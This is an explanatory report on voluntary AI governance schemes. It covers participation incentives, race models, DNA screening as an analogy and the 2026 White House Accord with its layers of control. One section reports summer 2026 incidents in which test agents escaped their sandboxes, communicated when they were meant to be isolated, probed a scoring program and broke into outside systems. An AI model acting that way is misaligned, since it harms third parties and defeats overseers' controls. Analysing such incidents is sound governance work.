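# Company participation in voluntary AI governance

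## What voluntary AI governance is and which companies it concerns

Voluntary AI governance is the attempt to steer AI development through promises that no law requires companies to make. Typically a government drafts or endorses a short text and companies sign it. They may promise to test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, or let outsiders examine them. The United States gathered the first large set of these promises in July 2023. Britain and South Korea announced another in May 2024, the European Union published a code of practice in July 2025, and the United States added two more schemes in 2026.

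Some jurisdictions, such as the European Union and California, also have laws on the subject, but these are new, and much of what governments ask of AI companies is still voluntary. A voluntary commitment applies only to the company that makes it. The people who design and criticise these schemes disagree about how much that matters and whether a law would do better.

### From pledge to law

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a general-purpose model can do many tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise to do something that no law requires of the company. A *binding rule* is a legal duty that applies whether or not the company agrees, with a penalty for breach. Under *co-regulation*,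 a law sets the duty, and a code that companies may join sets out one way to meet it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, treat the choice between mandatory and voluntary obligations as a key difference between jurisdictions. This distinction is a useful first approximation, but actual schemes sit along a scale, depending on the consequences a company faces for doing nothing.

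A bare pledge is the easiest kind of voluntary commitment to ignore. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties or timeline, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). A company that signed it and did nothing would risk embarrassment if its inaction became known.

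A pledge is easier to check if it requires companies to report. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish a document on how they would handle severe risks from their models. An outsider can check whether the document exists and what it commits the company to.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) is co-regulation. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act backs it, and the act's duties apply whether or not they sign. Plain legal duties, such as those in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, are at the far end of the scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the wording of the two texts. The EU Code's passage on risk levels begins "Signatories will", and the matching passage of the California law begins "A large frontier developer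 shall".

Even a legal duty can leave much of its content to the company. The California law, for example, requires a large developer to write its own safety document, publish it and comply with it.

Conversely, a scheme that is voluntary on paper may put more pressure on companies than the word suggests. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and expressly authorises no mandatory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order "voluntary in form" and pointed to the classified benchmarks and government review window that it creates. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and spoke of a "de facto licensing regime", as Nolan reported in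 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Whether he is right depends on what happens to a company that declines, which the order's text cannot settle.

Schemes can also move along the scale over time. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies that signed in 2023 said they intended to keep their promises until regulation covering the same issues came into force. The Accord also allows for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

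### Joining, complying and staying

A company can "participate" in a scheme in three senses. It can join by signing, comply by doing what the text asks, and stay by continuing to comply once that goes against its interests, for example when a rival is about to release a stronger model. News coverage is mostly about joining, because signing happens on a known day and is photographed.

The Seoul promise shows that companies can join a voluntary commitment without complying with it, let alone continuing to comply when that goes against their interests. Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish a safety document, and four more joined later. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. At least eight of the twenty had therefore not complied with the part of the promise that is easiest to check. Since those eight had not started complying, there was no way yet to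 tell whether they would continue under pressure.

The most visible way for a company to fall short is to publish nothing. Wang and colleagues list others: a company may claim to take part but change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do the work in a way that outsiders can't verify. A company can also leave quietly. All twelve documents that METR compared allow for revision, so a company can weaken a promise by issuing a new version, without taking its name off any list. Such clauses are reasonable because knowledge of the risks changes quickly, but they make it hard to say when a company has left.

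A company can also meet a scheme's terms without the scheme having caused it to. The Boston Globe reported in *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023) that, according to experts, the first White House promises already matched the signatories' existing practice. In such a case, a company may comply fully even though the promise has almost no effect on its behavior. The promise might still matter later if it stops a company from dropping the practice.

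### What a safety framework contains

At Seoul, companies promised to publish *safety frameworks*, in which each company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company first identifies the harms it fears, most often help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each harm, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Companies test their models against the thresholds, usually during training, before release and afterwards. If a model crosses a threshold, the company tightens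 security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy and run. It also limits what the released model will do for its users. OpenAI promises to hold back a "High" model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to apply safeguards to a "Critical" model during development.

The frameworks differ in what they commit companies to, and how firmly. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine define capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Each company writes its own thresholds and, unless a law or outside auditor intervenes, also runs the tests and judges the results.

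### The frontier developers

There is no official register of frontier developers, and published lists disagree. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware, May 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI as the five major American laboratories. That list omits Meta, which Nolan counted as a major laboratory three months later and which signed the Accord. A reasonable American list for late 2026 is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Musk's company SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are borderline cases. Both have published safety frameworks for their own models, but they matter at least as much as suppliers of computing to others. Nvidia, which signed the Accord, is also borderline because its main business is the chips that nearly everybody else uses for training.

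In China, the relevant companies are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Nolan describes their releases as landing "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". The releases are open-weight, which means the companies publish the models' weights for anyone to download and run. None of the three signed the 2023 White House commitments or the Accord, and none is among the twelve companies that METR counts as having a safety framework.

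Europe's main candidate is the French company Mistral, though it is debatable whether its models are capable enough to put it in this group. METR's count does not include it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google.

So the list is short, around ten companies on a generous count, and much of the reason is cost. The American firms whose leaders met Trump in September 2026 are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure, according to Rugaber and colleagues, and few companies anywhere can raise money on that scale.

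Skilled people are scarce too, though this is harder to measure. In August 2026, four senior Google researchers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, left to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. They remained tied to Google through its parent company, Alphabet, which invested in the start-up and agreed to supply its computing for at least the first year, Nolan reported. Governments recruit from the same small pool. Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, spent four days as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

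The last reason is that a company alone decides who may use a model before its release, so without a law that compels access, a government that wants to examine the model has to ask. Examination by a government body or an outside evaluator before release is called *pre-release testing*. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's centre had agreements for such testing with the five laboratories on the Tom's Hardware list and had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers also use unreleased models themselves. Such a model was involved when agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Nolan notes that many governance proposals have overlooked this internal use.

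Once thousands of people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or enforce limits on its use. Any promise about the period after release then becomes largely ineffective.

### The main schemes

Five schemes come up again and again in the argument over voluntary governance.

| Scheme | Date | Sponsor | Number of companies | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
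| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government (Biden) | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Voluntary |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 at first, later 20 | Voluntary |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | Open to all providers of general-purpose models | Voluntary code under a binding law |
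| US pre-release testing order (Executive Order 14409) | June 2026 | US government (Trump) | Not public | Voluntary for developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | US government (Trump) | 6 | Voluntary |

The figure for the June order is missing because of a government decision. Officials completed the testing framework in August 2026, but the White House had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

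The other figures need care. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant activity carried out by companies that have joined, and a long list of signatories can have lower coverage than a short one. The sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business is software rather than frontier models. Wang and colleagues question whether a promise to protect model weights suits companies that largely do not develop models. The Accord has only six signatories, but they include all five leading American developers. It has no Chinese signatory, and Microsoft and Amazon did not join, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

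### Three positions

There are roughly three views on what to do about these companies. Supporters of company-led commitments believe that developers understand the technology best and can adopt and revise safeguards faster than a legislature can, so government should encourage them to police themselves. Supporters of legally backed commitments accept that companies should work out much of the detail, but expect them to keep their commitments only if breaking them, or refusing to make them, has legal consequences. Supporters of mandatory rules argue that the developer most in need of restraint is the least likely to volunteer for it, so the law should set the same duties for every frontier developer, whether or not it agrees to them.

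## Why participation limits what a voluntary scheme can achieve

Developers control access to their unreleased models, so a government with no law to compel them needs their cooperation to have dangerous abilities found and removed before release. A voluntary scheme can secure that cooperation only from the companies that join.

A voluntary scheme can reduce risk only through what its members do. How much it achieves depends on its coverage, how far members comply, and how demanding its commitments are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members carry out 80% of the relevant work, that they do 75% of what they promised, and that full compliance would halve the danger from a company's work. The scheme then removes 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 30%, of the total danger. It would remove none if any of the three numbers were zero, for example if no company signed or if every signatory ignored its commitments.

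### One company outside

That multiplication works for harms that add up across companies, such as data centres' electricity use. If five of six equally large companies halve their consumption and the sixth changes nothing, the total falls by five twelfths.

Other harms need only one source. If a single model gives a group the help it was missing to make a biological weapon, the care that five other companies took does not reduce the damage. To see how much risk an outsider adds in such a case, consider an example with invented numbers. Six developers each have a 5% chance of a serious failure over some period, and the failures are independent. The chance that all six avoid a failure is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 73.5%, which leaves a 26.5% chance of at least one. Now suppose that a scheme's safeguards cut a member's risk to 1%.

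| Situation | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|
| No company joins | 26.5% |
| All six join | 5.9% |
| Five join, and the sixth stays at 5% | 9.7% |
| Five join, and the sixth rises to 10% | 14.4% |

With one company outside, that company alone carries about as much risk as the five members together (5% against 4.9%). Improving the members' safeguards can't help much, because even perfect ones would leave the total at 5%. Still, five companies out of six deliver 82% of the reduction that all six would, so one abstention reduces the benefit by roughly as much as it would if the harm were additive. The last row is much worse because customers who dislike the members' restrictions move to the outsider, which grows and hurries, doubling its own risk. The scheme then loses about two fifths of the benefit it would have with all six companies.

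Independence means that a failure at one company doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. But developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so they may overlook the same flaws. Failures would then cluster, making the chance of at least one lower than 26.5%, but the company outside the scheme would matter more. In the extreme case, anything that gets past one company's safeguards also gets past all weaker safeguards. The total risk then equals the risk at the least careful company, which is 5% both before the scheme and after five of the six companies have joined.

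Someone who wants forbidden help can try different companies' models until one provides it, so the models that refuse only delay that person.

### A strict text or a long list

Since no company has to sign a voluntary scheme, its drafters need terms that the companies they want will accept. Each added duty makes joining more demanding and may lead a company not to sign, most likely the one that would have to change the most. Dropping the duty keeps that company in the scheme, but its signature then commits it to less.

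In the invented example, a strict text that cuts each member's risk to 1% but attracts only four of the six companies leaves a total risk of 13.3%. A weaker text that all six sign does worse if it cuts each company's risk to 3% (16.7% in total) and better if it cuts it to 2% (11.4%). The better choice therefore depends on how much risk each clause removes and which companies would refuse to sign because of it, and both are hard to estimate.

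Older voluntary schemes tended to be lenient. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites a review by Darnall and Carmin of 61 environmental agreements, mainly in the United States. Two thirds did not require participants to set environmental targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirements. This would be expected if drafters weakened the requirements to attract members, though the figures don't rule out other reasons, such as a sponsor that never wanted strict requirements. The White House Accord also fits this pattern, since all five leading American developers signed it and it has no penalties or timeline.

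### Free-riding and minimum numbers

Even a company that wants a scheme to succeed may prefer to leave the work to others. A company that does this is *free-riding*, which means it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself.

In a second invented example, six firms can each join a safety pact at a cost of 10. Each firm that joins produces a benefit of 3 for every firm, itself included, perhaps because an accident anywhere would damage trust in the whole industry. Joining therefore costs a firm 10 and returns only 3 to it, however many others have joined, so none joins. All six gain nothing, although each would have gained 8 if all had joined.

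| Number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | no outsiders |

A *minimum-participation clause* lets a pact take effect only once a set number of firms have joined. If the minimum is four and exactly four firms have joined, no member gains by leaving, because that would end the pact and cut its own payoff from 2 to 0. The two firms outside also stay put, since joining as the fifth member would lower a firm's payoff from 12 to 5. The pact is therefore stable, but the two firms that do nothing gain the most from it.

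Under a pact that needs all six firms, each firm earns 8 and none can free-ride. But the pact collapses if any firm refuses, whether because its costs are unusually high or because it wants better terms. After one refusal, the other five would each earn 5 by going ahead anyway and nothing by abandoning the pact as agreed. A firm that expects them to go ahead will therefore refuse, hoping to earn 15 instead of 8. A minimum of four avoids this problem. If one of the four left, the remaining three would each lose 1 by continuing, so their threat to disband is believable even if it isn't written down.

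Economists call an agreement *self-enforcing* when each member does better by staying than by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. They have used the idea to study cartels and environmental treaties, notably in Scott Barrett's *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Treaties must meet this test because no higher authority can hold governments to them. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) applies the same test to companies.

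In one model, a regulator sets a limit on an industry's total emissions and threatens to tax every firm if the industry exceeds it. In an example with two firms, each emits 10 units and the limit is 16. If both cut to 8, each earns 96. If only one participates, it has to cut to 6 and earns 84, while the other still emits 10 and earns 100. If neither participates, both are taxed and each earns 64. Exactly one firm therefore participates, because it earns 84 rather than 64 by doing so, and the other stays out because joining would reduce its earnings from 100 to 96. With many identical firms, the only stable number of participants that meets the limit is the smallest number at which participating is no worse for them than paying the tax.

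Dawson and Segerson conclude that an industry can meet its target despite free-riding, but at a higher cost, because some firms make all the reductions.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on participants being able to make up for outsiders by cutting their own emissions further. A careful AI developer can't offset a rival's dangerous model because it can't reduce its own risk below zero. The result also assumes that firms are certain to face a tax if they fail, and AI companies face no such certainty. Checking compliance also costs money. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that even a voluntary agreement needs enforcement, and they study how the expense affects how many firms take part.

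### Models of an AI race

A company that stays out of the pact above merely avoids a cost. In a race, it may also get ahead of the members.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

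The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth e times the safety level to it. But it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(e × n). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

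With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's progress. If teams can see how close the race is, a leader with a rival just behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is awkward for governance schemes, which usually ask companies to disclose more. But the researchers also note that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

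The model contains no pact, but one is easy to add. In a race between two teams, with μ and e equal to 1 and no information about capabilities, suppose one team promises full safety and keeps its word. If the other team believes the promise, its best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races out of three, and the chance of disaster is about 12%, compared with 50% if neither team promises and zero if both do. The other team free-rides because its expected payoff is 0.54, slightly more than the 0.50 it would get by promising as well. The team that promised gets 0.33, which is still better than the 0.25 each gets in an unrestrained race.

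This calculation is more favourable to partial schemes than the example of the six developers, in which the outsider's risk rose from 5% to 10% because it won business from the members. Here, the outsider is more careful than it would have been in an open race, because a slower rival puts it under less pressure. The effect of a partial scheme therefore depends largely on whether outsiders use their advantage to spend more time on safety or to take the members' customers.

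*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a less formal account of what makes restraint possible, based on five conditions. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust each other to do the same ("high trust"), if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful ("shared upside"), and if they all lose a lot when everyone is careless ("shared downside"). It also helps if a company that is careful alone loses little ("low exposure") and one that exploits the others' care gains little ("low advantage"). In the six-firm pact, the lone member's loss of 7 is its exposure, and the gap between an outsider's 12 and a member's 2 shows the advantage of staying out.

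Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs that stand in the way, such as the belief that companies' interests conflict more than they do. This can help when companies hold such beliefs, but the six firms in the example understand their situation perfectly, and without a minimum number none of them joins.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which developers can make safety pledges. Two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers copy strategies that have worked well for others.

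Taking precautions is worthwhile for each developer if the risk of disaster is high enough, while both do better by skipping them if the risk is low enough. At risks in between, both would be better off taking precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them. If skipping them makes a developer one and a half times as fast, this dilemma arises at disaster risks from about 33% to 78%.

Before the race, the two developers can agree to take precautions, but the agreement stands only if both accept it. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the cheat down, though a developer that does so may also slow itself. A developer that never pledged goes unpunished. Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with punishing all risk-taking. When punishment was not very efficient, pledges reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, where precautions would leave both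 developers better off but developers tend to skip them. When punishment slowed its target a lot and the punisher little, punishing only broken pledges avoided suppressing risk-taking that left both developers better off. But when punishment was inefficient, some developers still pledged and then skipped the precautions.

In the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy was to pledge, then take precautions only if the rival also pledged. This removes the advantage of staying out, but it also means that one refusal leaves both developers without safeguards. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, not the public, so the "beneficial" risk-taking that pledges protect may not benefit anyone else. Pledging is voluntary in the model, but a developer that breaks its pledge faces a penalty, unlike a signatory of the Accord.

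### The case of made-to-order DNA

The DNA synthesis industry has had a voluntary safety scheme since 2009, which covers most of the market but not all of it. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus, so a careful company compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

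Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening method. Their announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, put their combined share at about 80% of worldwide capacity. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium now has 36 companies, with about 80% of the global market. Membership has grown sevenfold with little sign that coverage has increased, although both percentages are rough and capacity and market share are different measures.

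The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. The true share may be lower, because a company can follow the consortium's protocol without joining.

Companies have a commercial reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and that a provider that skips it may win the order instead. NTI adds that as DNA gets cheaper, the fixed cost of screening weighs more heavily on the companies that do it. Customers and regulators also have trouble telling which companies screen. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there is no agreed way to verify that a provider screens effectively.

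Coverage of 80% should catch most people who order something dangerous by mistake or without much thought, but a determined buyer needs only one company that doesn't check. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore describes a single poorly regulated supplier as a loophole that can defeat the system for everyone.

A malicious buyer still has to find a company that will let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, and that a malicious buyer can't tell from public information which companies might let an order through. If the buyer can't tell, every attempt carries a high chance of detection, so partial coverage works as a deterrent.

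The American government has tried to reach the remaining companies through their customers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers were to receive federal life sciences funding only if they bought from companies that met the framework's screening standards. In May 2025, before most of the framework had taken effect, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days.

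The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a large improvement. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must use a system verified by the government's standards institute to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in a laboratory. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

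But a supplier whose customers are all privately funded can ignore the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to close this gap, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into a single bill that covers every supplier.

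Companies that screen are among those asking for such a law, which fits the pact example. They already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who do not run DNA companies, signed an open letter that also called for mandatory screening, The Decoder reported in *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Industry support also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes the rules in its own interest. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the challenges for American policy.

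An American law would still not cover providers in other countries. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* finds no binding global standard, and ChinaTalk puts about 34% of the world's providers in China. But Hopkins thinks foreign companies might adopt screening without a treaty in order to sell to American buyers, who by Hopkins's estimate make roughly 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide.

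### Where the argument fails

A voluntary scheme needs companies to participate, but signing up is not enough. If all six developers in the first example sign and three of them do nothing, the chance of a serious failure is 16.8%, the same as if those three had refused to sign. Yet coverage measured by signatures would be 100% instead of 50%.

Only voluntary schemes need a company's consent, so the power to refuse doesn't give companies a veto over AI governance as a whole. A legislature can require tests, demand access to unreleased models and punish a company that refuses. Such a law has limits too, since officials have to find out what companies are doing and some companies are outside its jurisdiction.

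A voluntary scheme can eventually affect companies outside it too, by preparing the rules that later bind them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces American policy back to steps that companies began taking about 20 years ago, partly so that any government requirements would be well reasoned. The process has been slow in the DNA industry. The consortium had existed for 17 years when the White House issued its November 2026 policy, and privately funded buyers are still free to order from a company that does not screen.

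## The case for commitments led by the companies

The American government has tried to spread DNA screening by attaching conditions to research money, but it has so far left frontier AI safety mostly to the companies. "It's all self-regulating," President Trump said of the White House Accord in September 2026, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies wanted the public and their customers to be confident that the technology works as intended. He called the Accord "a start" and one "that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

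The signatories don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology, and safety". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "very real risks" and said the way to address them was "still under discussion", so his signature doesn't show that he thinks voluntary promises are enough.

### Expertise and speed

The argument from expertise is that developers know more about their models than officials do. A developer has the unreleased model, the records of its tests and the people who trained it, so an official who wants to write a rule has to get this knowledge from the company. By the time the rule takes effect, the company may be working on a different model, and the rule may require the wrong test or address an outdated problem.

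The Accord leaves responsibility for safety with the companies, which know the technology. It begins, "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk* summarises a post in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described some of this work. It includes evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so that the company finds problems before a product goes on sale.

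Officials depend on companies' knowledge, but that doesn't mean companies should decide whether safeguards are compulsory. A legislature can ask companies what works and then require it, or require each company to write a plan and follow it, as California does. A company that knows how to use a safeguard may still not use it if it would delay a product.

Speed is a better argument for voluntary commitments. Anthropic disclosed the first of its incidents with AI agents on 30 July 2026, and the Accord followed two months later. The Accord had no timeline, but officials and companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, without a bill or a public consultation. The DNA screening policy, which didn't need Congress either, took about 18 months. That comparison overstates the Accord's advantage, however, because the DNA policy sets detailed requirements, which take time to work out, while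 the Accord fits on one page.

Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise than laws. Suppose a legislature had passed a law in 2023 that required developers to test only what a chatbot says. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, frontier models can now use software tools and perform tasks with many steps, so companies also need controls on what a model does. Developers would have to keep running tests that missed the newer danger until the legislature amended the law. A company that wrote its own tests could change them as soon as it noticed the problem.

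This is a good reason not to write a particular test into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since a law can require companies to control serious risks and let a regulator update the method. The flexibility that lets a company strengthen its safeguards in a week also lets it weaken them just as quickly.

### Small companies, foreign companies and China

Rules can favour large incumbents because part of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company may welcome the rule because it keeps small rivals out. Under a voluntary scheme, a start-up that can't afford the audit can decline to join.

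A law can avoid this problem by exempting small developers, as California does by requiring only large ones to publish a safety document. Voluntary schemes can also favour incumbents, because large companies tend to be present when officials discuss the terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss how the government would handle frontier models. Nolan reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept its rulebook private. Under the Accord, the signatories will meet to set standards and best practices. If those standards suit companies with very large budgets, smaller ones may struggle when customers or legislators later expect them to meet the same standards.

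Voluntary commitments can apply across borders more easily than laws. Developers often release the same model in many countries, and a single set of commitments that many governments accept could spare them conflicting requirements. The Seoul commitments, for example, cover how American companies develop their models, which Britain and South Korea could not easily have regulated from abroad.

The Accord makes little use of this advantage, since all six signatories are American. It also doesn't replace state laws, which signatories must still follow. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a wave of state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, as well as safety audits in Illinois.

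Trump's main argument against restrictions is competition with China. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said on the day of the signing, Rugaber and colleagues reported. He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". The reasoning is that rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so the American lead would shrink and might disappear, along with its economic and military advantages. The most capable models might then come from companies that had never accepted American safeguards.

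The argument about competition with China assumes that safety rules slow developers down. If Huang is right that safety and innovation don't conflict, compulsory safeguards needn't help China. If they do conflict, a company that keeps its voluntary promises will lose time too. A supporter of the Accord can reply that legislators are more likely than engineers to demand work that takes time without making anything safer, and that mistaken laws are hard to repeal. The dispute is then about whether legislators would choose worse safeguards than companies, and competition with China only makes a bad choice more harmful.

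A country that is ahead "by a lot" can accept some delay without losing its lead, but Nolan describes Chinese models as close to the American frontier, which suggests that the American lead is smaller than that.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The Accord followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

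Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. It disclosed three of them together on 30 July. Those three came from misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that Meta has also disclosed a test in which a model went beyond its environment.

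These incidents give some support to the argument from expertise, because only the developers held the records needed to work out what the agents had done. But they also count against it, because the companies that knew these systems best had set up the faulty tests, and in the Hugging Face case the victim went public before the developer knew its agents were responsible.

### What the six companies signed

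"Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explains that the Accord uses the term for AI in general, following Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
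- **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

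Suppose an agent in a test starts probing a computer outside its environment. The company's monitoring should detect this and stop the agent. If the alarm fails, the checking team should find the fault and have the engineers repair it. The auditor might examine past alarms and try to trigger new ones. If managers postponed the repair to meet a release date, the auditor could tell the board committee, whose members can pressure those managers.

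Pichai compared the arrangement to the financial controls at large corporations. The resemblance is close, since those companies also check their own accounts, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of directors oversee the process. But federal law, notably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires this of companies listed on American stock exchanges, and their auditors work to shared professional standards, whereas the Accord has no such law or standards behind it.

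It also leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the results. Besides having no penalties, it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will examine. The findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. The layers also don't set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, although most published safety frameworks state conditions for doing so.

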